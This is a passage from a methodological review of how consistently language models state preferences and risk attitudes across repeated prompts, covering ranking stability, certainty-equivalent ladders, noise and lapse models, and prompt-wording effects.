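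Answers differed more between models than between prompts. Huang and colleagues measured the differences with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and rises as they overlap less. It was 0.36 to 0.50 between Llama models of different sizes, and 0.13 to 0.33 when the prompt changed, for example to a different traveller or season. A model's leading answers can therefore be nearly the same every time and still poorly predict those of a larger or smaller model from the same family.

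These numbers are stated probabilities, not choices. A model that gives Chicago a probability of 30% might name Chicago in every trial if asked to pick one destination. The study shows that models can repeat a forecast consistently, but not how often they would repeat a choice.

### Stable answers and less stable rankings

A model that always gives the same answer to a pair of films can still produce different rankings. Jee and Shaw built five rankings of 200 films for each model, using 4,000 comparisons per ranking. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. Each model's average correlation was between 0.831 and 0.925.

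The lowest value belonged to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the three models that never changed an answer in the repetition test. Sampling variation is very unlikely to explain this. A more likely cause is that each ranking used different questions. The 200 films form 19,900 possible pairs, so 4,000 comparisons cover at most about a fifth of them. The procedure also chose later pairs based on earlier results and randomized the order of the two films each time. If a model has a position bias, the order alone can change which film wins.

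Such rankings are consistent enough to support conclusions about groups of films, but less reliable for ordering films only a few places apart. In all eight models, films that critics admired but few people paid to see beat commercial hits that critics ignored in 66% to 88% of direct comparisons.

The Bradley-Terry strengths also have a different meaning at a temperature of zero, where the model gives almost the same answer every time a question is repeated. If the fitted strengths give one film a 70% chance against another, that figure reflects how regularly films with such strengths beat each other across many pairs. It describes how well a single ranking fits the choices, not how often the model would choose that film if asked again.

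Jee and Shaw's own checks support this reading. Between 3.8% and 12.7% of triples formed cycles, compared with 25% for random choices and 16.1% to 19.9% for choices simulated from the fitted Bradley-Terry strengths. The simulation added random variation that the models' answers mostly lacked. Even so, the strengths correctly predicted only 69% to 83% of the choices in held-out pairs. Many of the errors must therefore come from choices that the models would repeat rather than from chance.

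Changing the wording slightly made little further difference. Jee and Shaw asked four of the models which film they preferred, which they liked more and which was closer to their taste. The rankings for these three questions had average correlations of 0.843 to 0.884, about the same as when one wording was repeated. When the researchers asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, the correlation with the other rankings fell to about 0.3, but that is a different question, and a person might reasonably answer it differently too.

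### One noisy ordering or several orderings

If a single ranking fails to predict some choices, the model may have more than one. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that each answer may come from one of several rankings, each internally consistent. The model might apply one standard on one call and another on the next. Across many questions, these rankings would play a role similar to that of the reasoning paths in the previous section.

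Suppose a model uses each of these orderings in a third of its trials:

- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

Suppose a model ranks three options as A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B, picking one of these orderings at random with equal probability on each trial. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A in two thirds of trials each. Each ordering is consistent, but the majority choices form a cycle. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same effect in elections.

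Suppose instead that an AI model has one ordering and its answers vary because of noise. If it chooses A over B in two thirds of trials and B over C in two thirds, the Bradley-Terry model predicts A over C in 80%, compared with 33% in the example with three orderings. Asking only about A and B cannot separate the two explanations, because both predict independent answers that favour A two thirds of the time. Researchers have to compare choice shares across several pairs, and more repetitions make the difference clearer.

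Chawla and colleagues base their test on *strong stochastic transitivity*. If a chooser picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two shares. They measure the average shortfall from this rule over all triples of options. To allow for sampling variation, they simulate answers from a single ordering and check whether the real shortfall is larger than in the simulations.

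The researchers ran the test on seven open-weight models and four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks asked for judgements about which joke is funnier and which person a runaway car should hit. The other two had correct answers and asked which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The models saw every pair in both orders and in four wordings. In nearly every case, the shortfall was too large to be explained by a single ranking with noise, even when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

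Choices based on a single scale can still fail the test. Chawla and colleagues assume that the noise is the same for all options, while the Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* gives each option its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 3 for A and 0.1 for the other two. The chooser picks A over B in 63% of trials, B over C in practically all of them, and A over C in only 75%, which breaks the rule even though there is just one scale. Cycles like the one in GPT-OSS 20B are stronger evidence against a single scale. They can't occur under the Thurstone model, because the option with the higher average is always more likely to be chosen, whatever the variances.

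Having rejected a single ordering, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five. The probability of choosing i over j is

P(i over j) = Σₖ wₖ [αₖ ÷ 2 + (1 − αₖ) ÷ (1 + exp(−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)))]

Here wₖ is the share of trials that use ordering k, and αₖ is the chance that the model picks at random within that ordering. Otherwise, the choice follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the utilities of ordering k. The researchers report an effective number of orderings that accounts for their weights. Two orderings with equal weights count as 2, while two with weights of 90% and 10% count as 1.4.

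On the runaway-car dilemmas, this number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. In most cases, the mixture predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering did. The gains were largest on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. A flexible model that only fitted noise would tend to do worse on unseen pairs, so these gains are good evidence of a pattern that one Bradley-Terry scale misses.

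It is less clear that the pattern consists of separate value systems, because several orderings also appeared in the factual tasks. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver 41st among American cities by population in its main ordering and third in two others. The correct rank is 19th. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. Something similar could happen with moral choices if a model is unsure how to interpret a few of the people described.

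Several orderings can't explain Gemma 4 31B's results on three of the four tasks, where its answers broke the rule for a single ordering but the mixture contained only one. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that noise shared between related options could look like a mixture, and that nobody has yet confirmed the orderings independently, for example by checking whether a model's written reasoning differs between them. Their method recovered up to four orderings well in tests on artificial data but did worse with five, so the figure of 4.89 should be treated with some caution.

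The distinction matters even to someone who uses a model only once. If the model has a single noisy ordering, its answer mostly changes when it rates the options about equally. But if it has several orderings, one call can reverse many choices at once, including some that the model would make firmly on another call.

### Repeatable answers that contradict each other

Repeating a question shows whether a model's answer is stable, but stable answers to two related questions can still contradict each other. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) looked for such contradictions in six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model a short description of what a person wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel, and asked for amounts in dollars. Each model answered each of the 300 questions 15 times,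 in separate calls.

Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for one item. Others showed two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them. Answers to the first kind of question imply an answer to the second.

Suppose a model says that a traveller would pay at most $400 for one flight and $450 for another, and the tickets cost $300 and $320. The first flight is worth $100 more than its price and the second $130 more, so the second could cost another $30 before the traveller became indifferent. If the model's average answer is $60 when asked directly for that amount, the two methods differ by $30.

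More repetitions would not remove this disagreement. If single answers to each question have a standard deviation of $20, the average of 15 answers has a standard error of about $5, and the comparison of all three averages has a standard error of about $9. A gap of $30 is therefore too large to be explained by chance. With 1,500 answers per question, the comparison's standard error would fall below $1, but the gap would still be about $30.

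Ford and colleagues made 48 comparisons of this kind for each model. Depending on the model, the disagreement was too large to be explained by sampling variation in 42% to 88% of them. In 2% to 13% of the comparisons, the two methods clearly favoured opposite items, so a booking program's choice would have depended on which kind of question it used. The researchers also searched for the set of item values that came closest to all the average answers. The remaining error averaged 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

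Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest significant disagreements, but its remaining error was the largest of the six models for both flights and hotels, so the low count doesn't show that it was the most consistent. The likely explanation is that its individual answers varied more, which made real contradictions harder to tell from chance. A significance test can detect smaller contradictions when a model's answers are steadier, so a steadier model can fail more often for that reason alone.

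The calculation assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to the person at every price. That is reasonable for small differences in airfare but less so for rent that takes up much of someone's income. Ford and colleagues also used only one wording for each kind of question and did not ask people the same questions. People's stated willingness to pay is known to depend on how researchers ask. The results therefore don't show whether the models contradict themselves more than people do, or which of the two answers is closer to what the person in the description would want.

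## How varying choices become an error in measured risk attitude

When a model changes its answer on a choice ladder, the certainty equivalent shifts, and a researcher may read this as a change in the model's attitude to risk. The size of the shift depends on how gradually the model switches from the gamble to the sure amount as that amount rises.

Take the ladder with a 50% chance of 20 tokens against sure amounts from 5 to 15, in steps of 1. A *logistic choice curve* gives the probability that the model takes the sure amount s:

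P(sure) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(s − c) ÷ w))

Here c is the certainty equivalent and w is the width of the switch. The table compares two models with c = 9.5, one that switches sharply (w = 0.1) and one that switches gradually (w = 1). It also lists the variance of a single answer, p(1−p), on each rung.

| Sure amount | P(sure), w = 0.1 | Variance | P(sure), w = 1 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 1.1% | 0.011 |
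| 6 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.9% | 0.028 |
| 7 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 7.6% | 0.070 |
| 8 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 18.2% | 0.149 |
| 9 | 0.7% | 0.007 | 37.8% | 0.235 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 62.2% | 0.235 |
| 11 | 100.0% | 0.000 | 81.8% | 0.149 |
| 12 | 100.0% | 0.000 | 92.4% | 0.070 |
| 13 | 100.0% | 0.000 | 97.1% | 0.028 |
| 14 | 100.0% | 0.000 | 98.9% | 0.011 |
| 15 | 100.0% | 0.000 | 99.6% | 0.004 |

A simple way to estimate c from one run is to subtract the number of sure choices from 15.5. A model that takes the gamble when the sure amount is 9 tokens or less, and the sure amount when it is 10 or more, makes six sure choices, so the estimate is 9.5.

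Because the eleven answers are independent, the variance of the count is the sum of their variances. This sum is 0.013 for the sharp switch and 0.99 for the gradual one, so the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.12 token for the sharp switch and 1.0 token for the gradual one. Averaging 50 runs divides the standard deviation by √50, or about 7, which reduces it to 0.14 token for the gradual switch.

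When the switch is spread over several rungs and the ladder extends well beyond it on both sides, the variance on this ladder is close to w, so a switch four times as wide doubles the error.

### What goes wrong in a single run

With the sharp switch, the model chooses the gamble up to 9 tokens and the sure amount from 10, as expected, in nearly 99% of runs. With the gradual switch, it does so in only about 20%. In another 31% it switches once but at the wrong amount, and in the remaining 49% it switches back and forth.

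Suppose a model takes the gamble at 5, 6 and 7 tokens, the sure amount at 8, the gamble again at 9 and 10, and the sure amount from 11. A researcher would put the certainty equivalent at 7.5 using the first switch, 10.5 using the last switch, and 9.5 using the count. Over many runs with w = 1, the first switch averages 8.7 and the last 10.3. More repetitions would not bring either average closer to 9.5. A stray sure choice low on the ladder makes the first switch come earlier, whatever the later answers are.

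Stray answers in either direction affect the count equally, but even one shifts it by a whole token. About 30% of single runs with the gradual switch give 10.5 or more, so a researcher with only one run would often misclassify this slightly risk-averse model as risk-seeking.

A run may also contain no switch. A model with a certainty equivalent of 4 and a width of 1 takes the sure amount on all eleven rungs in about 60% of runs. The count is then 4.5, the same as when a model with a certainty equivalent of 1 takes every sure amount. Such a run shows only that the switch probably lies near or below the bottom of the ladder.

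### Fitting a curve

The counting rule illustrates the arithmetic, but researchers normally fit a curve to the answers from many runs. Mikaelson and colleagues fit the logistic curve to the share of sure choices on each rung and take the point where it crosses 50% as the fitted value. If the switch is gradual and lies well inside the ladder, this value has about the same error as the count.

The researchers estimate that error by simulation. They first move the observed share of sure choices at each rung slightly towards 50%, so that unanimous rungs can vary too. They then draw 50 new answers per rung using the adjusted shares, fit the curve again and record the certainty equivalent. The standard error is the standard deviation of 2,000 such values.

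Mikaelson and colleagues then multiply the standard error by √50 and report the result as "sampling stability", so a higher number means less stable answers. This number measures how much single runs vary. A model with w = 1 would score about 1.0, although the certainty equivalent estimated from all 50 runs has a standard error of only about 0.14.

The fitted curve also gives the width of the switch. Mikaelson and colleagues measure it as the distance over which the probability of the sure choice rises from 25% to 75%, which is 2.2 times w. They call a switch gradual if this distance is at least one rung, so on this ladder w must be at least 0.46.

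Position bias can make a sharp switch look gradual. Suppose a model always switches from the gamble to the sure amount at 8.5 tokens when the sure amount is listed first, and at 10.5 when the gamble is listed first. When the answers from both orders are combined, the model takes the sure amount half the time at both 9 and 10 tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore add a term for the order of the options when they measure the width of the switch.

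A logistic curve can only rise or only fall, so it cannot describe a model that takes a sure 9 tokens more often than a sure 10. Small dips like this are normal with 50 trials per rung. Mikaelson and colleagues count a dip as a reversal only if the share of sure choices falls by more than both 5 percentage points and 2.25 standard errors. A fall from 42 sure choices out of 50 to 32 would count as a reversal, but a fall to 38 would be treated as noise.

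They leave curves with reversals out of their pooled results. This excludes the largest shift in their token experiments, about 4 tokens for Qwen3-8B.

They also exclude curves whose fitted certainty equivalent lies at an end of the ladder, and cases where a model takes the sure amount on the lowest rung or the gamble on the highest. They treat the second kind as a failure to do the task, which is reasonable when the lowest sure amount equals the gamble's worst outcome. It would be too strict on a ladder from 5 to 15, because a very risk-averse chooser could sensibly prefer 5 tokens to an even chance of 20 or nothing. Excluding such choosers can make the remaining models look more moderate as a group.

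### The limit set by the steps

If a model always chooses the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but always chooses a sure 10 tokens over the gamble, its certainty equivalent could be anywhere between 9 and 10. Using the midpoint, 9.5, as the estimate is a convention. Repeating the same questions does not narrow this range, because the model gives the same answers each time.

This is why a model that maximises expected value usually scores near 9.5 on this ladder, not 10. A sure 10 tokens has the same expected value as the gamble, so a risk-neutral model has no reason to prefer either. If it always takes the sure amount in a tie, it switches between 9 and 10 and scores 9.5. It would score 10.5 if it always took the gamble, and 10 if it chose each equally often. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore describe 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality.

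Mikaelson and colleagues report a certainty equivalent of 9.50 for several models, with a 95% interval from 9.02 to 9.98, which covers almost the entire gap between the rungs at 9 and 10. The interval includes every certainty equivalent that fits the answers nearly as well as the best one, and after a perfectly clean switch between these rungs, almost any value in the gap does. Because the interval excludes 10, the risk-neutral value, a reader could mistake it for proof of mild risk aversion. To avoid this mistake, they label a model risk averse or risk seeking only if its interval clears the risk-neutral point by more than half a rung.

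The counting rule hides this uncertainty. With w = 0.1, averaging 50 runs would reduce its standard deviation from 0.12 to below 0.02, which looks precise. But the count would still average 9.42 if the true certainty equivalent were 9.25 instead of 9.5. The small standard deviation reflects steady answers and gives little information about where in the gap the switch lies.

Smaller steps reduce the problem. For dollar gambles, Mikaelson and colleagues used 41 sure amounts spaced 2.5% of the expected value apart, which would be a quarter of a token on this ladder. Researchers could also move the rungs to 9.5 and 10.5, so that no question is a tie and a risk-neutral chooser is measured at 10.

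When the switch is gradual, using smaller steps reduces the error little more than repeating the run would. With w = 1, one run in half-token steps (21 trials) and two runs in whole-token steps (22 trials) both give an error of about 0.71 token.

### Estimating preference and noise together

A ladder covers only one gamble. To predict choices between other gambles, researchers can use a structural model, which combines a formula for how attractive each option is with a formula for how noisily the AI model chooses. They then look for the parameter values in both formulas that best explain all the answers.

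Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, do this for choices between two investments, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. They value an option at its average payoff minus b times the average of its squared payoff. A positive b means risk aversion, because squaring gives extra weight to large payoffs and so penalises options whose payoffs are spread out. In the ladder's terms, the gamble has an average payoff of 10 and an average squared payoff of 200, so

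P(sure) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k[(s − 10) − b(s² − 200)]))

where k measures how closely the choices follow the values. A certainty equivalent of 9.5 corresponds to a b of about 0.005, and one of 8 to about 0.015.

For commercial models, whose internal scores are hidden, Buchanan and Foster ask each question repeatedly and find the k and b that make the observed numbers of A and B answers most likely. Temperature affects only k, so in principle noisier answers aren't mistaken for a different risk attitude. But b is the ratio of two estimated numbers, and it becomes very uncertain if the choices hardly respond to the payoffs.

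The formula for the preference must be chosen carefully, because some formulas make strong risk aversion hard to tell apart from noise. Buchanan and Foster cite a warning about this by the economists Apesteguia and Ballester. Suppose the utility of x tokens is (1 − exp(−ax)) ÷ a, where a higher a means more risk aversion, and the noise has a fixed size of 1. A chooser with a = 0.083 has a certainty equivalent of 6.3 and takes a sure 8 tokens in 72% of trials. For a chooser with a = 0.5, the certainty equivalent is 1.4, but the predicted rate is also 72%, because greater risk aversion shrinks all the utility differences relative to the noise.

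The full ladder would separate these two choosers, since the first takes a sure 5 tokens in 31% of trials and the second in 70%, but a study with few questions might not. The formula with b avoids this problem because the difference in value between two options changes linearly with b. But it can't give this gamble a certainty equivalent below about 5.9 unless 20 tokens are worth less to the chooser than some smaller amount.

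Mikaelson and colleagues decided against a structural model because they saw no good evidence that one stable utility formula fits language models. Their certainty equivalents need fewer assumptions, but each one applies only to the gamble that produced it.

### Two kinds of noise

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, separate two ways in which choices can depart from a preference. With limited *precision*, a model usually picks the better option but errs more often when the options are close, as on the logistic curve. In a *lapse*, it picks at random whatever the options are worth. For one-off choices, their rule applied to the ladder is

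P(sure) = (1 − ε) ÷ (1 + exp(−(s − c) ÷ w)) + ε ÷ 2

where ε is the share of trials with a lapse.

The researchers studied social and environmental preferences rather than risk. They had three open-weight models play games such as contributing tokens to a common fund, and estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. They estimated these weights jointly with precision, lapses and habits such as planning only one round ahead.

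The answers alone don't show whether a preference is stronger or the choices are more precise, as with the utility gaps between pairs of options. Abels and colleagues address this by making the weights for money, inequality and the environment add up to 1, so only their relative size counts as preference.

To help measure the noise, they collected ten repetitions in 100 of the 500 situations for each game, and one in the other 400.

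Predictions of unseen choices got worse when the analysis assumed almost perfect choice and estimated only the preferences. This supports modelling the imperfections, but it doesn't show the effect of noise alone, because the simpler analysis also assumed that the AI models plan perfectly to the end of the game.

Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. A small contribution could reflect indifference to the partner or poor planning. Their starting assumptions also favour choices close to the best available option, so when there is little data, the method tends to attribute odd answers to unusual preferences.

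### When random picks look like a risk attitude

Random picks pull the counting estimate towards the middle of the ladder. A model that always picks at random makes 5.5 sure choices per run on average, so its average estimate is 15.5 − 5.5 = 10. If a model picks at random in a share ε of trials, its average estimate is (1 − ε) times the estimate without lapses, plus 10ε. The table shows the result for three models with sharp switches.

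| Share of random picks | Strongly averse | Near neutral | Strongly seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.5 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| 50% | 8.25 | 9.75 | 11.75 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A strongly risk-averse model that answers half the questions at random would therefore look only mildly risk-averse. If a new version of the model made fewer random choices, its certainty equivalent would fall from 8.25 towards 6.5, and a researcher who ignored noise would conclude that the model had become more cautious.

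The estimate moves towards 10 because 10 is the middle of this ladder, not because it is the gamble's expected value. On a ladder from 5 to 12, a model that picked at random every time would have an estimate of 8.5 and look risk-averse.

The error is less predictable when the fitted curve has no term for lapses. Random picks split equally between the two options do not move the point where the true choice probability is 50%, but they make the fitted curve too flat. With 20% random picks and a sharp switch at 7.5, the fit gives a certainty equivalent of about 7.8 and a width of 1.7 instead of 0.1. With the switch at 5.5, it gives a certainty equivalent of about 3.6, which is below the bottom of the ladder and further from the middle than the true value.

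Questions at the ends of the ladder help researchers distinguish lapses from a gradual switch. A model with c = 9.5 and w = 1 takes a sure 5 tokens in about 1% of trials, while a model with a sharp switch and 20% random picks takes them in 10%, or about 5 times in 50. Questions far from the certainty equivalent do little to locate it, but researchers can't estimate the lapse rate without them.

Lapses may also split unevenly between the options. If the sure amount is always option A and the model falls back on "A" in 20% of trials, the count for a model at 9.5 drops to 8.5, which looks like risk aversion. Swapping the options in half of the trials splits these lapses evenly and brings the count back to about 9.6.

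## How much risk attitudes vary from run to run

Leading models of 2026 give nearly the same certainty equivalent each time a researcher repeats a choice ladder in the same words. Mikaelson and colleagues tested four of them on the gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens. The standard deviation of the certainty equivalent across runs was below 0.04 token for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and 0.31 token for Claude Opus 5, which is about a third of the step between two rungs. Some other models vary more, and answers also vary more when the model has to judge for itself how risky a situation is.

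### Four frontier models on one ladder

Mikaelson and colleagues ran each model through the 5-to-15-token ladder 50 times at a temperature of 1. They left reasoning at each provider's default setting because several of the models can't switch it off. They then repeated the procedure with changed prompts to compare the variation from sampling with the variation from wording. The table gives their results in tokens.

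| What changes between prompts | Claude Opus 5 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (spread of single runs) | 0.312 | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.002 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.022 | 0.185 | 0 |
| Order of the two options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure amounts shown together or separately | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| An added sentence | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

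A higher "stability" score means a less stable model, according to a caption in the paper's appendix. The label seems to have misled Mikaelson and colleagues themselves. They call Opus 5 "substantially more stable than the other models" because it scored 0.312 and the others scored less than 0.04, but the scores in their table make it the least stable of the four.

The standard deviation of 0.312 token is for a single run. The certainty equivalent estimated from all 50 runs has a standard error of 0.312 ÷ √50, or 0.044 token, so its uncertainty from sampling variation is only about 0.09 token either way.

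The counting rule from the previous section, which adds up the variances p(1−p) of the eleven answers, shows roughly what behaviour could produce these numbers. By that rule, a model would have a spread of 0.312 if its answer never changed on ten of the rungs and it gave the less common answer in about 11% of trials on the other one.

Just one different answer out of 50 on a single rung would give a spread of √(0.02 × 0.98), or 0.14 token. The figures for Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash are all well below this. Each model probably gave 50 identical answers on nearly every rung, with the small remaining spread coming from the way the simulation adjusts unanimous results slightly towards 50%. The figures therefore don't show that Gemini 3.8 Flash is fifteen times as steady as GPT-5.6 Sol.

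Unanimous answers can also hide some variation. Suppose a model gives the less common answer in 3% of trials on each of the two rungs beside its switch. Its true spread would be 0.24 token, not far below that of Opus 5, but there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance that the less common answer never appeared in 100 trials across those two rungs.

The results for the reworded prompts make this unlikely. One stray answer in 50 moves the counted certainty equivalent by 0.02 token, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's certainty equivalent stayed within 0.004 token across about 30 rewrites. These rewrites contain about 3,000 trials on the two rungs beside the switch, so a stray rate of even 0.1% would probably have shown up. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because Mikaelson and colleagues calculated the 0.004 figure from the 80% of rewrites with the least variance.

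### Wording moves Opus 5 further than repetition does

Mikaelson and colleagues varied the prompt by asking for the answer as a letter, in a structured data format or in free text. They also rewrote the instructions in the style of a legal contract, a game show and a detective novel. They added sentences such as "It is a Tuesday" to some prompts. In others, they told the model that most people choose the certain amount, or that the question was part of an AI safety evaluation.

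The wording rows of the table use a different statistic from the first row. Each gives the largest difference between certainty equivalents for different versions of the prompt, with each certainty equivalent estimated from 50 runs. If wording had no effect on Opus 5, the estimates for two versions would still differ by about 0.05 token on average by chance, and the middle 80% of estimates for 37 rewrites would span about 0.11 token. The differences for Opus 5 are several times larger than this in every wording row, so sampling variation can't explain them.

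The way the sure amounts were presented had the largest effect. Opus 5's certainty equivalent shifted by 1.459 tokens depending on whether the model saw all eleven amounts in one prompt or each in a separate call. A researcher who used only one of these formats could report the result to within 0.09 token without detecting this shift.

Showing all the amounts together also makes the spread harder to estimate. The simulation treats answers at different amounts as independent, but a model that sees the whole list can use one switching point for all of them. If it switches at 8.5 tokens in half of its calls and at 10.5 in the other half, its certainty equivalent has a true standard deviation of 1 token. Its answers would split evenly at 9 and at 10 tokens and not vary at other amounts, so the simulation's counting rule would give a standard deviation of √0.5, or about 0.71 tokens.

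A zero in the table could also mean a small shift rather than none, because the ladder can't locate a clean switch within the gap between two rungs. If a new wording moved the real switching point from 9.1 to 9.9, the table would still show zero. The table therefore shows only that rewording moved GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash by less than a rung, if at all. A ladder with finer steps might detect smaller effects.

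Raising the stakes clearly changed the risk attitudes of even steady models, an effect that repeating the token ladder would not have revealed. Mikaelson and colleagues ran an experiment with dollar gambles whose expected value rose from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the expected value to avoid the gamble. For Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, that figure rose from about 5% to about 15%. On the same scale, the spread of single runs on the token ladder is about 3% of the expected value for Opus 5 and 0.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

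The effect of wording also depends on the situation the prompt describes. In three realistic scenarios where the worse outcome was just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips, rewording moved the certainty equivalent by 15% to 24% of the ladder's length. That would be 1.5 to 2.4 tokens on a ladder from 5 to 15. In three matched scenarios where the same outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, rewording moved it by only 1% to 6%.

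Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that the stated consequence gives the model one obvious rule to follow, and that without it the model chooses separately in each response whether to maximise the quantity or be careful. If that is right, these open-ended scenarios should also produce more variation between identical prompts, but the reported shifts come from rewording, so they don't test this.

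### Older models and models that switch gradually

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in three sizes (nano, mini and full). These models also ran at temperature 1 but could reason only within the visible answer, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of the four frontier models.

Newer model generations generally varied less from run to run, possibly because they calculate expected values more often, although GPT-5.6 mini varied more than GPT-5.4 mini. Larger models varied less than smaller ones. The label for this measure in the results figure is "permutation stability", apparently another name for sampling stability.

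The certainty equivalents themselves changed far more between generations. The average for the full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, the risk-neutral score on this ladder. The smaller models' averages changed less steadily. GPT-4 mini averaged 7.23 tokens and its successor, GPT-4.1 mini, averaged 10.02. GPT-5.4 nano averaged 7.06, while GPT-5.6 nano was within half a token of risk neutrality. A user who replaced one of these models with the next could therefore see a shift of two or three tokens, many times the spread of single runs for any of the four frontier models.

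In a larger set of 21 tests with tokens and realistic scenarios, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often switched gradually rather than sharply from the gamble to the sure amount. Mikaelson and colleagues rarely or never saw gradual switches in the other models. Single runs vary more when the switch is gradual, as the previous section showed.

The spread of single runs was not reported for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 as it was for Opus 5, but the widths of the 95% intervals allow a rough comparison. When the models chose on behalf of a person, the interval for the certainty equivalent was 0.79 tokens wide for Kimi K3, 0.62 for GLM-5.2 and 0.25 for Opus 5. All three answered the same questions on the same ladder, so single runs of Kimi K3 probably varied about three times as much as those of Opus 5 on this prompt. The comparison works only for models with some mixed answers, because a perfectly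 clean switch from one option to the other also produces a wide interval on this ladder.

These models show that the near-zero figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 don't apply to current models in general.

### When the model must judge the risk itself

The token ladder gives the model every probability and payoff. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses three tasks in which the model must estimate the risk from incomplete information. The model steers a drone across a grid with walls and an unseen wind, assigns a patient one of five urgency levels based on changing vital signs, and divides a portfolio between assets of low, medium and high volatility.

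The model also rated the risk in each task from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted its decisions into five categories, from most cautious to most aggressive. They repeated the low-, moderate- and high-risk conditions 30 times each, with no memory between trials.

The table gives two measures of consistency. The *relative standard deviation* is the standard deviation of the risk ratings divided by their average, and a low value means the ratings hardly changed. The *modal share* is the percentage of decisions that fell into the most common category when the model had given similar risk ratings. Each cell lists the relative standard deviation first and the modal share second, both in percent.

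| Model | Drone | Triage | Investment | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 / 99 | 0.0 / 100 | 0.5 / 100 | 0.2 / 99.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.1 / 100 | 1.0 / 100 | 8.0 / 86 | 4.0 / 95.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7 / 89 | 4.3 / 91 | 6.3 / 83 | 6.1 / 87.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.7 / 94 | 3.5 / 100 | 8.9 / 70 | 7.0 / 88.0 |
| Grok 4 | 24.3 / 78 | 12.1 / 66 | 12.0 / 97 | 16.1 / 80.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 51.6 / 100 | 7.6 / 93 | 1.5 / 96 | 20.2 / 96.3 |

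Sonnet 4.5 was almost perfectly repeatable on both measures. Grok 4 was much less repeatable, especially in triage, where only 66% of its decisions at a similar level of stated risk fell into the most common category. If the other 34% had all fallen into one category, two trials would have disagreed about 45% of the time, and more often if those decisions had been spread over several categories.

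The averages in the last column hide large differences between tasks. Gemini 3 Pro had a modal share of 100% in triage and 70% in investment, while Grok 4 had 66% in triage and 97% in investment. Either model's overall score is therefore a poor guide to how consistently it would triage patients.

The relative standard deviation can exaggerate variation when the average rating is low. Ratings with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 have a relative standard deviation of 50%. If the model had rated safety instead of danger, the same judgements would have an average of 90 and the same standard deviation, so the relative figure would be less than 6%. Qwen3-Max's 51.6% in the drone task is a sign of unstable ratings, but it can't be compared directly with the spread of a certainty equivalent.

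### What the modal share leaves out

Sun and colleagues define risk attitude as the way a model turns perceived danger into action, so they compare decisions only between trials with similar risk ratings. This lets them distinguish a model that misjudges the danger from one that accepts it, but it also removes some of the variation a user would see.

Suppose a model reads the same patient record many times. In half of the trials it rates the risk at 40 and assigns the middle urgency level, and in the other half it rates the risk at 70 and assigns a more urgent level. The modal share is 100%, because all trials with the same risk rating get the same urgency level. But two trials picked at random would get different urgency levels half the time.

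Qwen3-Max's ratings in the drone task varied more than any other model's in any task, but its modal share was 100%. We can't tell from that share whether its flying was equally repeatable. It may have flown the same way whatever rating it gave, or more cautiously whenever it gave a higher one. For a hospital or a drone operator, the more useful number would be how often the decision changes when the situation stays the same, whatever rating the model gives.

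In the drone task, the model rates the risk after the flight, when it reviews what happened. A difficult flight could therefore raise the rating, rather than a higher rating making the model fly more carefully. Sorting the trials by this rating may make the decisions look more consistent than sorting them by a rating given beforehand.

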